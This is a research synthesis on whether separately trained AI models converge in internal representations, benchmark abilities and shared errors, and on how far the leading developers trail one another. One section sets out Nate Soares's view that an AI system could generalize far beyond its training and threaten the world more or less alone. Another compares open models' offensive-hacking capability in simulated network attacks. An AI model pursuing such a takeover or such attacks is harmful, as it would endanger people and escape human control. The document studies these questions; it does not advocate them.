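Greater depth also inflates the similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 80-layer networks have 6,400, so the highest score produced by chance tends to be higher for the deeper networks.

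Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They match each picture with a random caption, repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers, and do this many times. They then set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and rescale the real score s:

corrected score = max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

Suppose a pair of small networks scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40, and a pair of large networks scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. After correction, the small networks score higher than the large ones, at 0.25 compared with 0.20.

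The researchers applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly placed the same inputs near each other, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry. This is compatible with the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with identical geometry would also have identical neighbors.

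### Whether the overall structure converges too

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) disputes that convergence is only local. It points out that neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, the researchers looked for a global measure that ignores distances.

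They chose the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the least total length. In the toy example, network A's tree runs wolf–dog–cat–jellyfish–teapot and network B's runs teapot–cat–dog–wolf–jellyfish. The trees share two of their four links, wolf–dog and dog–cat. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, You and colleagues found that the trees in every pair shared more links than chance would explain, even after the shuffling correction. The overlap generally grew with model size.

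They then gave less weight to a shared link the more its length differed between the two networks. At a moderately strict setting, where a link whose lengths differed by 10% counted for 39% of its full value, neighbor overlap fell to 39% of its original level and tree overlap to 35%. Some drop was inevitable, since the penalty can only reduce the score. But the growth in overlap with model size also weakened as the penalty became stricter, which is more telling. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which items are related, at both scales, but much less on how far apart they are.

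The evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks, however, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. Both shared links in the toy example are nearest-neighbor links. In real vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that these made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. The tree measure therefore mostly repeats the local one, which would explain why You and colleagues found a correlation of 0.968 between the two. The remaining links matched more often than chance in over 90% of the model pairs, so the models agree somewhat on the larger structure, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

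They also question the evidence against global convergence. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the shuffling correction changed the trend in CKA with model size from positive (0.68) to negative (−0.85). They attribute this reversal to the correction's threshold, which depends on the layer with the highest chance level, because in this family that level grew faster than the score. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the correction did not change the trend's direction in any of the four families they tested, which leaves global convergence an open question.

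Neither trend is very secure. When Shi and colleagues changed only how they normalized the numbers before comparing middle layers in the BLOOMZ family, the trend in neighbor overlap went from 0.84 to −0.92, and the trend in CKA went from 0.70 to −1.00. Some similarity is well established, but whether it appears to increase with capability can depend on a technical choice that most readers would not notice.

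### What happens with millions of items

Ten neighbors out of 1,024 items is about 1% of the set, so the neighborhood is broad. If a collection contains only a few pictures of cars, any reasonably good network will place them near each other. In a collection with thousands of cars, a vision model's nearest neighbors may be cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model's may be captions that mention the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the overlap survives in such dense collections.

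Agreement about close neighbors mostly disappears as the collection grows. When each item's ten nearest neighbors were compared, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. That is still far above chance, but the two models disagreed about nearly every close neighbor. When the neighborhood always covered 1% of the items instead, the overlap stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details within them differently. This also changes what the Aristotelian hypothesis means, because the "local" neighborhoods that passed the shuffling test were broad categories too.

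Shi and colleagues reply that comparing a fixed number of neighbors in a larger collection measures similarity at a finer scale, so the fall in overlap does not contradict the earlier results. Their measurements still support the idea that the fine details differ. As they increased the collection from 256 to 16,384 images, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Overlap fell much more slowly between pairs of vision models, and hardly at all between copies of one small language model trained from different random starting points.

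Koepke and colleagues also tested whether 55 newer language models continued the original trend. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the recent models were no more similar to vision models than the strongest models in the original trend. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this to poor captions. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation between a language model's score on MMLU exam questions and its overlap with a vision model was 0.46. With careful descriptions written by people, it was 0.66, and it stayed at 0.59 when the researchers cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. They measured overlap using each item's ten nearest neighbors among 1,024 items, so their result supports the trend only for broad categories.

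Representations are much more similar between models that learn from the same kind of data, which is the more relevant comparison for rival AI developers. Herbst and colleagues found overlaps of around 0.5 between two language models or two vision models, compared with a little over 0.3 for the best pairings of a vision model with a language model. Koepke and colleagues compared how six language models ordered captions within a single category, such as one breed of dog. The correlations between models from different families were 0.94 to 0.98, so language models seem to share fine details as well as broad categories.

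This does not show that different ways of training produce the same representations, because the models were not trained very differently. Language models learn from overlapping web text, and most use similar designs. *LLMs on the Line* found that design hardly affects how loss translates into performance, but design may matter more for representations. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models that read text from left to right had higher CKA with each other than with a fourth that reads in both directions. Design predicted similarity better than the organization that trained the model or the source of its data did. This is suggestive at best, because the comparison included only four models and neighbor overlap did not separate the two groups.

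### Similar inputs, different answers

Most of these studies measured representations of captions and pictures, which give little evidence of how a model solves a problem. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) measured the representations of language models as they worked on problems. It used 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Most of the results come from the 14 smaller models, which make 91 pairs.

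They split each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could use the model's internal numbers to predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. They call the layers up to that point "pre-decision" and the later ones "post-decision".

| What Usama and Chang compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| Layers before the decision | 0.875 |
| Layers after the decision | 0.274 |
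| Hard problems (at most 4 of 14 models correct) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (at least 10 of 14 correct) | 0.830 |
| Hard mathematics problems | 0.76 |
| Easy mathematics problems | 0.89 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |
| Trained models | 0.612 |

Usama and Chang interpret the large drop after the decision as a sign that models encode a question in similar ways but work out the answer differently. That may be right, but the dividing line marks where correctness becomes readable, and the model may settle on an answer at a different point. Late layers also prepare the next token, and different model families split text into tokens differently, so part of the drop could come from the format of the output.

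The models were also more alike on the problems that most of them failed. One would expect the opposite if similarity came from an accurate picture of the world. Usama and Chang found that on harder problems, the models spread their attention more evenly over the text. Each layer then blends information from everywhere, which would reduce the differences between models. The correlation is moderate (0.41 to 0.48), and they did not test whether diffuse attention causes the similarity. Mathematics followed the opposite pattern. They suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

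The comparison with untrained models is the hardest to reconcile with the Platonic hypothesis. Networks with random parameters were more similar to each other than trained ones were, so much of the similarity must come from the shared transformer design, and training seems to make models less alike. Trained models could still become more alike as they get better, because that claim is only about how trained models compare with each other. The trained models' score of 0.612 is also far below their scores in the comparison by difficulty, which suggests that the scores depend a lot on which layers and problems are averaged.

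Usama and Chang did not subtract the chance level from these scores. Each difficulty group had only about 200 problems, while representations typically contain thousands of numbers, and chance inflates CKA most under these conditions. Neighbor overlap, which is much less prone to this inflation, was also higher on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584), and higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), so the inflation probably does not explain everything.

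Other evidence suggests that models can also use their representations in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes a method that finds, for each word, the direction in a model's internal numbers that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The sets of directions in different models mostly matched after a rotation. When the researchers took the direction for a word from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to one region of an image inside a vision-language model, the model said that object was there. The same method worked on an image classifier trained without any text. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the researchers changed one model's behavior with something taken from another. But the experiments tested naming objects, which is much simpler than the reasoning problems on which Usama and Chang found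 differences.

### From shared representations to shared abilities

Two networks with the same abilities can still get a low similarity score. For example, one network might represent an item as (2, 3) and add the two numbers to get its output, 5. Another might represent the same item as (20, 3) and multiply the first number by 0.1 before adding. The two networks always give the same output, but the second stretches one direction tenfold, which can change the distances between items, their nearest neighbors and the network's CKA with other networks.

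At least in simple networks, separate training runs can produce the same abilities with different internal representations. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of small linear networks on the same task from different random starting points. With plain gradient descent, none of the pairs met the study's standard for agreement on neighbors, distances or CKA, even with unlimited data. With weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, the pairs agreed reliably once they had enough data. The penalty removed arbitrary differences in representation that did not affect what the networks could do. A low similarity score is therefore poor evidence that two developers' models have different abilities.

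A high score doesn't prove that models have equal abilities either. Usama and Chang trained a classifier to predict from one model's internal numbers whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the classifier to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the models shared a little information about correctness. Deleting that information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers, so models can evidently hold the same information without using it much.

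The link between similarity and ability also depends on which ability is tested. In the study by Herbst and colleagues, language models that were more similar to vision models did better on science questions, with a correlation of 0.73, but not significantly better on grade-school mathematics. Science questions draw much more than multi-step calculation does on knowledge of what things are like, which pictures and text both contain.

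The evidence therefore supports convergence most strongly for general knowledge of the world. A developer that trains a large network on ordinary web data will probably get a model that represents concepts in much the same way as its rivals' models. That model could still be worse at using those concepts in long proofs or large programming projects. Researchers outside the leading companies can't check whether the best models represent concepts alike, because measuring a representation requires access to a model's internals, which they generally have only for open-weight models.

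## Whether separately trained models have the same strengths and make the same mistakes

Models with similar internal representations can still differ in ability, so researchers have also compared models' answers. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on most others, and models from rival companies often choose the same wrong answers. Both patterns may arise because learning itself leads models toward the same abilities, but they could also arise simply because developers serve the same customers, train on much of the same text and aim for the same benchmarks.

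### The general factor in benchmark scores

Epoch AI's general component, which accounts for about half of the variation in benchmark scores, is close to a plain average of scores in science, programming, mathematics and games. Its main weights are all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. The second component, the Claude pattern of strong multi-step work but weak vision and mathematics, was barely larger than random data would produce. GPT-5 and several versions of GPT-4o scored lowest on it.

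Other researchers have found an even larger general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found 90% across five benchmarks and 19 models. In tests of people, a general factor usually explains 40% to 60%. The choice of tests probably matters a lot, since models have less room to differ on a handful of similar benchmarks than on Epoch AI's few dozen. An early study of 29 models found separate factors for language modeling, comprehension and reasoning, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

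Part of the general factor comes from progress over time. Older models are worse than newer ones at nearly everything, so any sample that mixes the two will show a general factor. Krakauer removed this trend by comparing each model's scores with those expected for its release date. The factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, so models that scored higher than expected for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others too.

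Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length. But the later group contained only four models, and scores on older benchmarks such as MMLU were nearing the maximum, which left little real variation to analyze.

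When Krakauer subtracted the general factor, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations, and the average across all ten was −0.24. He interprets this as specialization that the general factor had hidden. But much of the negative correlation comes from the subtraction itself, which leaves how far a model is above or below its own overall level on each test. Those differences roughly cancel out, so with five evenly weighted tests, the average correlation would be about −0.25 even if they were pure noise. The remaining positive correlations between competition mathematics and graduate-level science (0.59) and between grade-school arithmetic and short programming tasks (0.53) are more informative. Some models may be relatively better at hard reasoning and others at routine execution.

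### One ability or many

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations of the general factor: in a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, and in a "contingent" world, developers work on many separate abilities because customers want them. The history of AI has examples of both. Early language models learned only to predict web text but outdid specialized systems at many language tasks, while AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else.

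On a new benchmark of tasks that no developer has trained for, scores should still follow the general factor in the deep world but not in the contingent one. Epoch AI suggests this test but points out that outsiders cannot tell which tasks are unusual for a model because they don't know what it was trained on. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract the most attention, which could make exceptions seem more common than they are. A developer could run a more direct test by giving one copy of a model extra training in programming alone and checking whether it also gets better at biology.

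Developers invest heavily in specialized training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, which would make little sense if improvement in one field carried over fully to the rest. Epoch AI considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than the Claude pattern, though the specialized training could still carry over well to other fields.

The answer affects what a lead would look like. In the deep world, a company that is ahead in general ability is also ahead in AI research. In the contingent world, a company could get far ahead in AI research alone by concentrating on it, and this might barely raise its overall benchmark score.

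### A core of reasoning that many routes would find

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares holds a much stronger version of the deep view. In a 2022 essay, he describes good capabilities as "something like an attractor well", which training tends to fall into. He argues that many kinds of training lead to the same ways of thinking accurately and usefully, because these rest on a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic underlies every case of counting and dividing apples. His main example is evolution, which produced general intelligence without foresight. Humans then reached the moon, although natural selection had never favored their ancestors for rocket engineering. He thinks nothing comparable draws an AI system's goals toward the ones its developers intended.

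If Soares is right, one developer would pull ahead even if different training methods converge on the same capabilities. At some point, its system would start to generalize far beyond its training, master fields such as physics and bioengineering, and threaten the world more or less alone. He says a common reply is that some larger actor, such as a state, would already have a slightly weaker system that could prevent this. He answers that humans pulled far ahead of other animals and can now use machines to fly faster and higher than any bird. Critics respond that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimizer, or that humans pulled ahead through culture, so a system that arises inside human culture could not make a similar leap.

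Another reply is that there is no threshold left to cross. A commenter on *a case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, a post that sets out Soares's view, sees "no such binary intelligence property left for us to unlock" and compares generality to Turing completeness, the property that lets a computer run any program in principle. Extremely simple machines have it, and there is no higher threshold of that kind. If intelligence is similar, today's models may already be general in principle but still need expensive training for each new skill.

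Benchmark scores cannot settle this dispute, because a general factor is compatible with both a steady rise in one ability and an approaching threshold. Soares expects little new evidence before the jump, so he concedes that people who doubt his view will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. He could still be right, but the similarity of today's models therefore only weakly supports the idea of a core of reasoning.

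### How companies' strengths differ

A strong general factor still leaves room for companies to have different strengths. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared 34 models from ten companies on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software, and GPQA Diamond. The scores had a correlation of 0.72, or 0.65 in a smaller set that left out duplicates and unverified scores. The line that best fits all 34 models is:

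science score = 0.513 × coding score + 46.4

A correlation of 0.72 means that coding scores account for about half of the variation in science scores. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly equal coding scores, 76.2 and 77.2, so the trend line predicts science scores of about 86 for both. Gemini scored 91.9 and Claude 83.4. On average, Google's main models scored 5.5 points above the line and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points below it.

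Amin also fitted a separate line for each company with enough releases. Each additional point in coding was associated with 1.15 more points in science at Google but only 0.23 at DeepSeek, a fivefold difference that Amin attributes to the quality of their training recipes. The comparison is fragile because Google's slope is based on five models, and leaving out Gemini 2.0 Flash lowers it from 1.15 to 0.57. DeepSeek's releases also started from a much lower coding score, 16.8 compared with Google's 60.4, so the two slopes cover different stages of progress. The companies themselves reported most of the scores.

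A company's strengths can also change quickly. DeepSeek went from 11.2 points above the common line to 4.7 below it over four releases. Without any retraining, GPT-5.4 gained 7.8 points relative to the line when it had more computing power to answer. That gain is larger than the average deviation of either Google or Anthropic, so some apparent differences between companies may come from how testers ran the models.

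Benchmarks near their maximum can also hide differences between models. The five best coding models in Amin's data scored within 1.3 points of each other in coding, but their science scores spanned 9.1 points.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Two models can get the same score but fail on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore examined which wrong answers models chose, using 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford University, and 349 on a leaderboard from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

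Separately trained models can agree on right answers because their sources describe the same world. For example, models that learned the capital of France from unrelated sources will all answer "Paris". But there are usually many ways to be wrong, so when two models make the same mistake, the most likely causes are things they share, such as an error that many websites repeat, a similar training method, or training on each other's outputs. Shared mistakes are therefore evidence that the models' training overlapped, and they make the models' agreement on right answers weaker evidence that each learned those answers independently.

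Shared errors can suggest that two models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. By comparison, two Llama models, one built on the other, agreed on 97%.

In general, models from the same company or with the same base design agreed on two to eight percentage points more of their errors. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. A simple version of it is:

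κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two models agree on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If they instead agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probabilities that models gave to each option.

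The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. This trend was stronger among models post-trained to follow instructions, so similar post-training may contribute to it. Preliminary checks suggested that using a Mamba design might not make mistakes more diverse, which fits the earlier finding that design matters less than data.

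### Whether hard questions explain the agreement

Independent models can also make the same mistake because a question is misleading. If one of three wrong options attracted 75% of all wrong answers, two completely independent models would choose the same wrong option 59% of the time when both were wrong, almost exactly the figure on HELM. Sometimes the answer key itself is wrong, and models that give the correct answer are marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up more of their remaining errors, which could make better models look more alike. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty may explain little of the trend they found.

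Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reached a less settled conclusion in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They estimated the difficulty of every answer option with a formula like the one behind the ECI, so that tempting wrong options counted as hard. Much of the excess agreement then disappeared on both leaderboards, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

The correction may remove too much, though, because it estimates difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the method treats the affected questions as hard. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed independent. As the researchers added models from other companies, they found that OpenAI's models agreed more than their abilities and the questions' difficulty would explain.

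On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the models are more varied, Jo and colleagues found two clusters that matched the models' origins better than their accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects, so at least some of these models' errors seem to come from shared sources. For HELM, which includes leading commercial models, the researchers could not tell whether the models were nearly independent or so alike that the method could not detect the similarity.

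*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, but this is poor evidence that the models share flaws. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who independently gave every event a 50% chance would therefore have perfectly correlated errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), which scored answers only as right or wrong, found an error correlation of 0.68 even between runs of the same model. Forecasting questions have the advantage that nobody can look up the answers in advance, but some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training.

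### The same recipe with different random seeds

If training strongly pulled models toward the same abilities, runs that differ only in their random seed should produce nearly the same model. The seed is a number that determines the network's starting parameters and often the order of its training data. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares five runs each of Pythia language models with between 14 million and 410 million parameters, measuring the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the runs' predictions on 4,662 tokens of text.

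The runs became more alike as they learned how common each word is, then diverged sharply as they began to use context. Later they slowly became more alike again, with larger models converging faster. The smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words, the runs ended further apart than they had started, even though their predictions improved throughout.

Training runs can diverge from each other while all of them improve. Suppose the next word has four possibilities, and only the first two are correct, with equal chances. Before training, two runs give each word 25%, so their divergence from each other is zero, and each run's divergence from the truth is 0.69. After training, one run gives the first word 70% and the second 28%, while the other does the reverse, and both give the remaining words 1% each. Each run's divergence from the truth has fallen to 0.12,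 but their divergence from each other has risen to 0.38. Models can therefore disagree more about rare words even as they learn, because limited evidence leads them to different approximations.

Some abilities appear in one training run and never in another. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten runs of each Pythia size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten runs succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters. The ability appeared suddenly, at a different time in each run, when parts of the network learned to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. Copying those attention patterns into a snapshot of the model from just before the ability appeared largely gave it the ability early.

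Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found a similar split in somewhat larger models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news text mixed with varying proportions of multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the smaller model's runs split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The runs that scored near zero had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. All the larger model's runs on this mixture scored about 25% or higher.

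All these models are more than a thousand times smaller than Microsoft's MAI-Base-2. The trend with size suggests that learning basic skills, such as copying a sequence, no longer depends on luck in frontier models. But the smaller Qwen model also became reliable when given more exam questions, and with fewer questions, some runs of the larger one still succeeded while others failed. Luck may therefore affect whether a model learns any skill that is rare in the training data relative to the model's capacity, which could include unusual skills even in very large models.

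An unlucky random seed would probably delay an ability at a leading developer, not prevent it, because the developer can add relevant data once it notices the gap. An ability that nobody tests for could stay missing for longer. These experiments do not cover large-scale reinforcement learning, where a small early difference between two runs could grow as training reinforces what each model already does well.

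## How far apart the leading developers are

Models with the same strengths and mistakes can appear years apart, so researchers measure the gap between developers by comparing dates. On public measures, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have mostly stayed within a few months of each other since 2024. Estimates of the best Chinese models' lag in 2026 range from about two months to more than eight, and much of that range comes from differences in how researchers measure it.

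### How researchers compute a lag

Researchers take the follower's best score and find when the frontier first reached it. As a formula:

lag(t) = t − max{s : F(s) ≤ B(t)}

B(t) is the follower's best score by date t, and F(s) is the highest score any developer had reached by date s. The follower's lag at date t is the time since F was last at or below B(t).

For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 152.7. The highest score was 150.5 until November 18, 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.4. By this measure, Z.ai was seven months behind.

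This calculation treats the scores as exact, but GLM-5.2's margin of error runs from 149.0 to 159.7. Epoch AI allowed for this uncertainty when it measured the average lag of open-weight models from January to May 2026. It repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and re-estimated every model's index from each sample. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier frontier model if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples.

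The average lag under this rule was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch AI had required the open-weight model to have the higher best estimate. The first rule can count an open-weight model as caught up even if its best estimate is lower, so noisier scores make the lag look shorter. The average capability gap over the same period was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take about seven months to cover, which is closer to the six-month lag than to the four-month one.

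A company's measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. The lag is smallest on the day the company releases a model, then grows by one day every day until its next advance. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was two weeks behind the frontier at its release in February 2026. By mid-June, Google still had no higher score in the index, so its lag had grown to more than four months, although its researchers had presumably made progress. Averaging over every day, as Epoch AI does, therefore tends to give a longer lag than measuring on release days.

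### Who has led

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023, by far the longest run in Epoch AI's data. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and the end of June 2026, 17 models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it the longest of these, for 98 days.

The leading company changed much less often than the leading model. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, so OpenAI stayed ahead for more than six months. From April to November 2025, first place passed from o3 to o3-pro, then GPT-5, then GPT-5 Pro, all OpenAI models. By Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI had the best public model for nearly all of the time from September 2024 to June 2026. Google led for about three weeks in spring 2025 and another three weeks late that year.

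OpenAI's small margins are better evidence of close competition. Its GPT-5.5 Pro led in June 2026 with 161.3, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. When margins are this small, the record of who led can change, because Epoch AI re-estimates all the scores whenever it adds models and benchmarks. In the late May 2026 version, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and would have led for two weeks that winter, but in the early July version it scored 155.1 and never led.

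The table applies the strict rule to models that nine companies released in the first half of 2026, using the July version of the scores.

| Developer | Model | Release | ECI | Frontier first reached this score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 23 | 161.3 | April 2026 | none |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 9 | 161.0 | April 2026 | 1.5 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19 | 155.1 | February 2026 | 0.5 months |
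| Meta | Muse Spark | April 8 | 154.6 | December 2025 | 4 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 19 | 153.2 | November 2025 | 6 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 16 | 152.7 | November 2025 | 7 months |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 20 | 151.4 | November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 24 | 149.7 | by August 2025 | at least 8 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 17 | 148.9 | by August 2025 | at least 8 months |

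Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within two months of the frontier. The American company xAI scored lower than all four Chinese companies, although its Grok 4 had been less than three months behind the frontier in July 2025. A company can therefore drop out of the leading group within a year.

OpenAI and Anthropic also pulled about six points ahead of Google that spring, but the gap did not last. On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a similar index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, though only selected users had access to the model. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third.

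Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied on its benchmark index. When it graded them by hand on tasks from its own research, against the standard it expects of its employees, Claude averaged 82% and GPT 65%. Benchmarks may not measure the qualities this work requires, such as judging which findings matter, so a tie in the scores does not rule out a meaningful lead.

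### Open-weight and Chinese models

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so studies of the gap between open and closed models also mostly measure the gap between China and the United States. But a company can choose to release a weaker model openly and keep its best one closed. On August 5, 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has an ECI of 140.6. Two days later it released GPT-5, which has an ECI of 150.0. The same company made both models, so the nine-point gap cannot reflect a difference in what developers know how to do. Alibaba also kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, and that model lags by six months, about as much as the best open Chinese models.

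The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first comparison in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks that each test a specific skill, such as taking apart a program or breaking into a website. The second is a set of simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. The network AISI describes in most detail has about 20 machines, and the attack has 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

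GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* makes a third comparison, matching each open model with the earliest closed model that had the same Artificial Analysis score. The table compares these results with the ECI and gives the closest closed model in parentheses.

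| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) | 2.2 months (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 months (Claude Opus 4.6) | 5 months (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| AISI, simulated network | almost 7 months (Claude Opus 4.5) | 7 months or more (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| ECI, strict rule | 7 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | at least 8 months (GPT-5) |

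DeepSeek V4 Pro had the smallest lag on record by the Artificial Analysis index but was at least eight months behind by the ECI, so the choice of test changed its measured lag by six months. The lag also depends on the subject. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall, which put it six months behind, but matched Claude Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity, which put it four months behind.

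Part of the explanation may be that developers of open-weight models train harder for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Epoch AI also thinks its ECI figures probably understate the gap for this reason. But this cannot explain everything in the table, because GLM-5.2 has a longer lag on the ECI, which relies heavily on public benchmarks, than on AISI's short tasks.

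Long tasks may also be harder for open-weight models. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the results from the short tasks because it has fewer networks. It also made no special effort to draw out the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

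The amount of computing power that testers allow can matter more than the gap between open and closed models. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that time horizons for offensive hacking, as measured by Lyptus Research, had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were also about 5.7 months behind, so their horizon would be about half that of the best closed models. But raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased its horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, a factor of 3.4, which is equivalent to about ten months of progress at the same pace.

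AISI gave all models the same number of tokens, which favors expensive models. At the prices it quotes, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. This might shorten the cheaper model's practical lag on tasks where repeated attempts help, but not on steps it can never complete.

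Later estimates still disagree. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months as of October 16, 2026, based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3. On December 3, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

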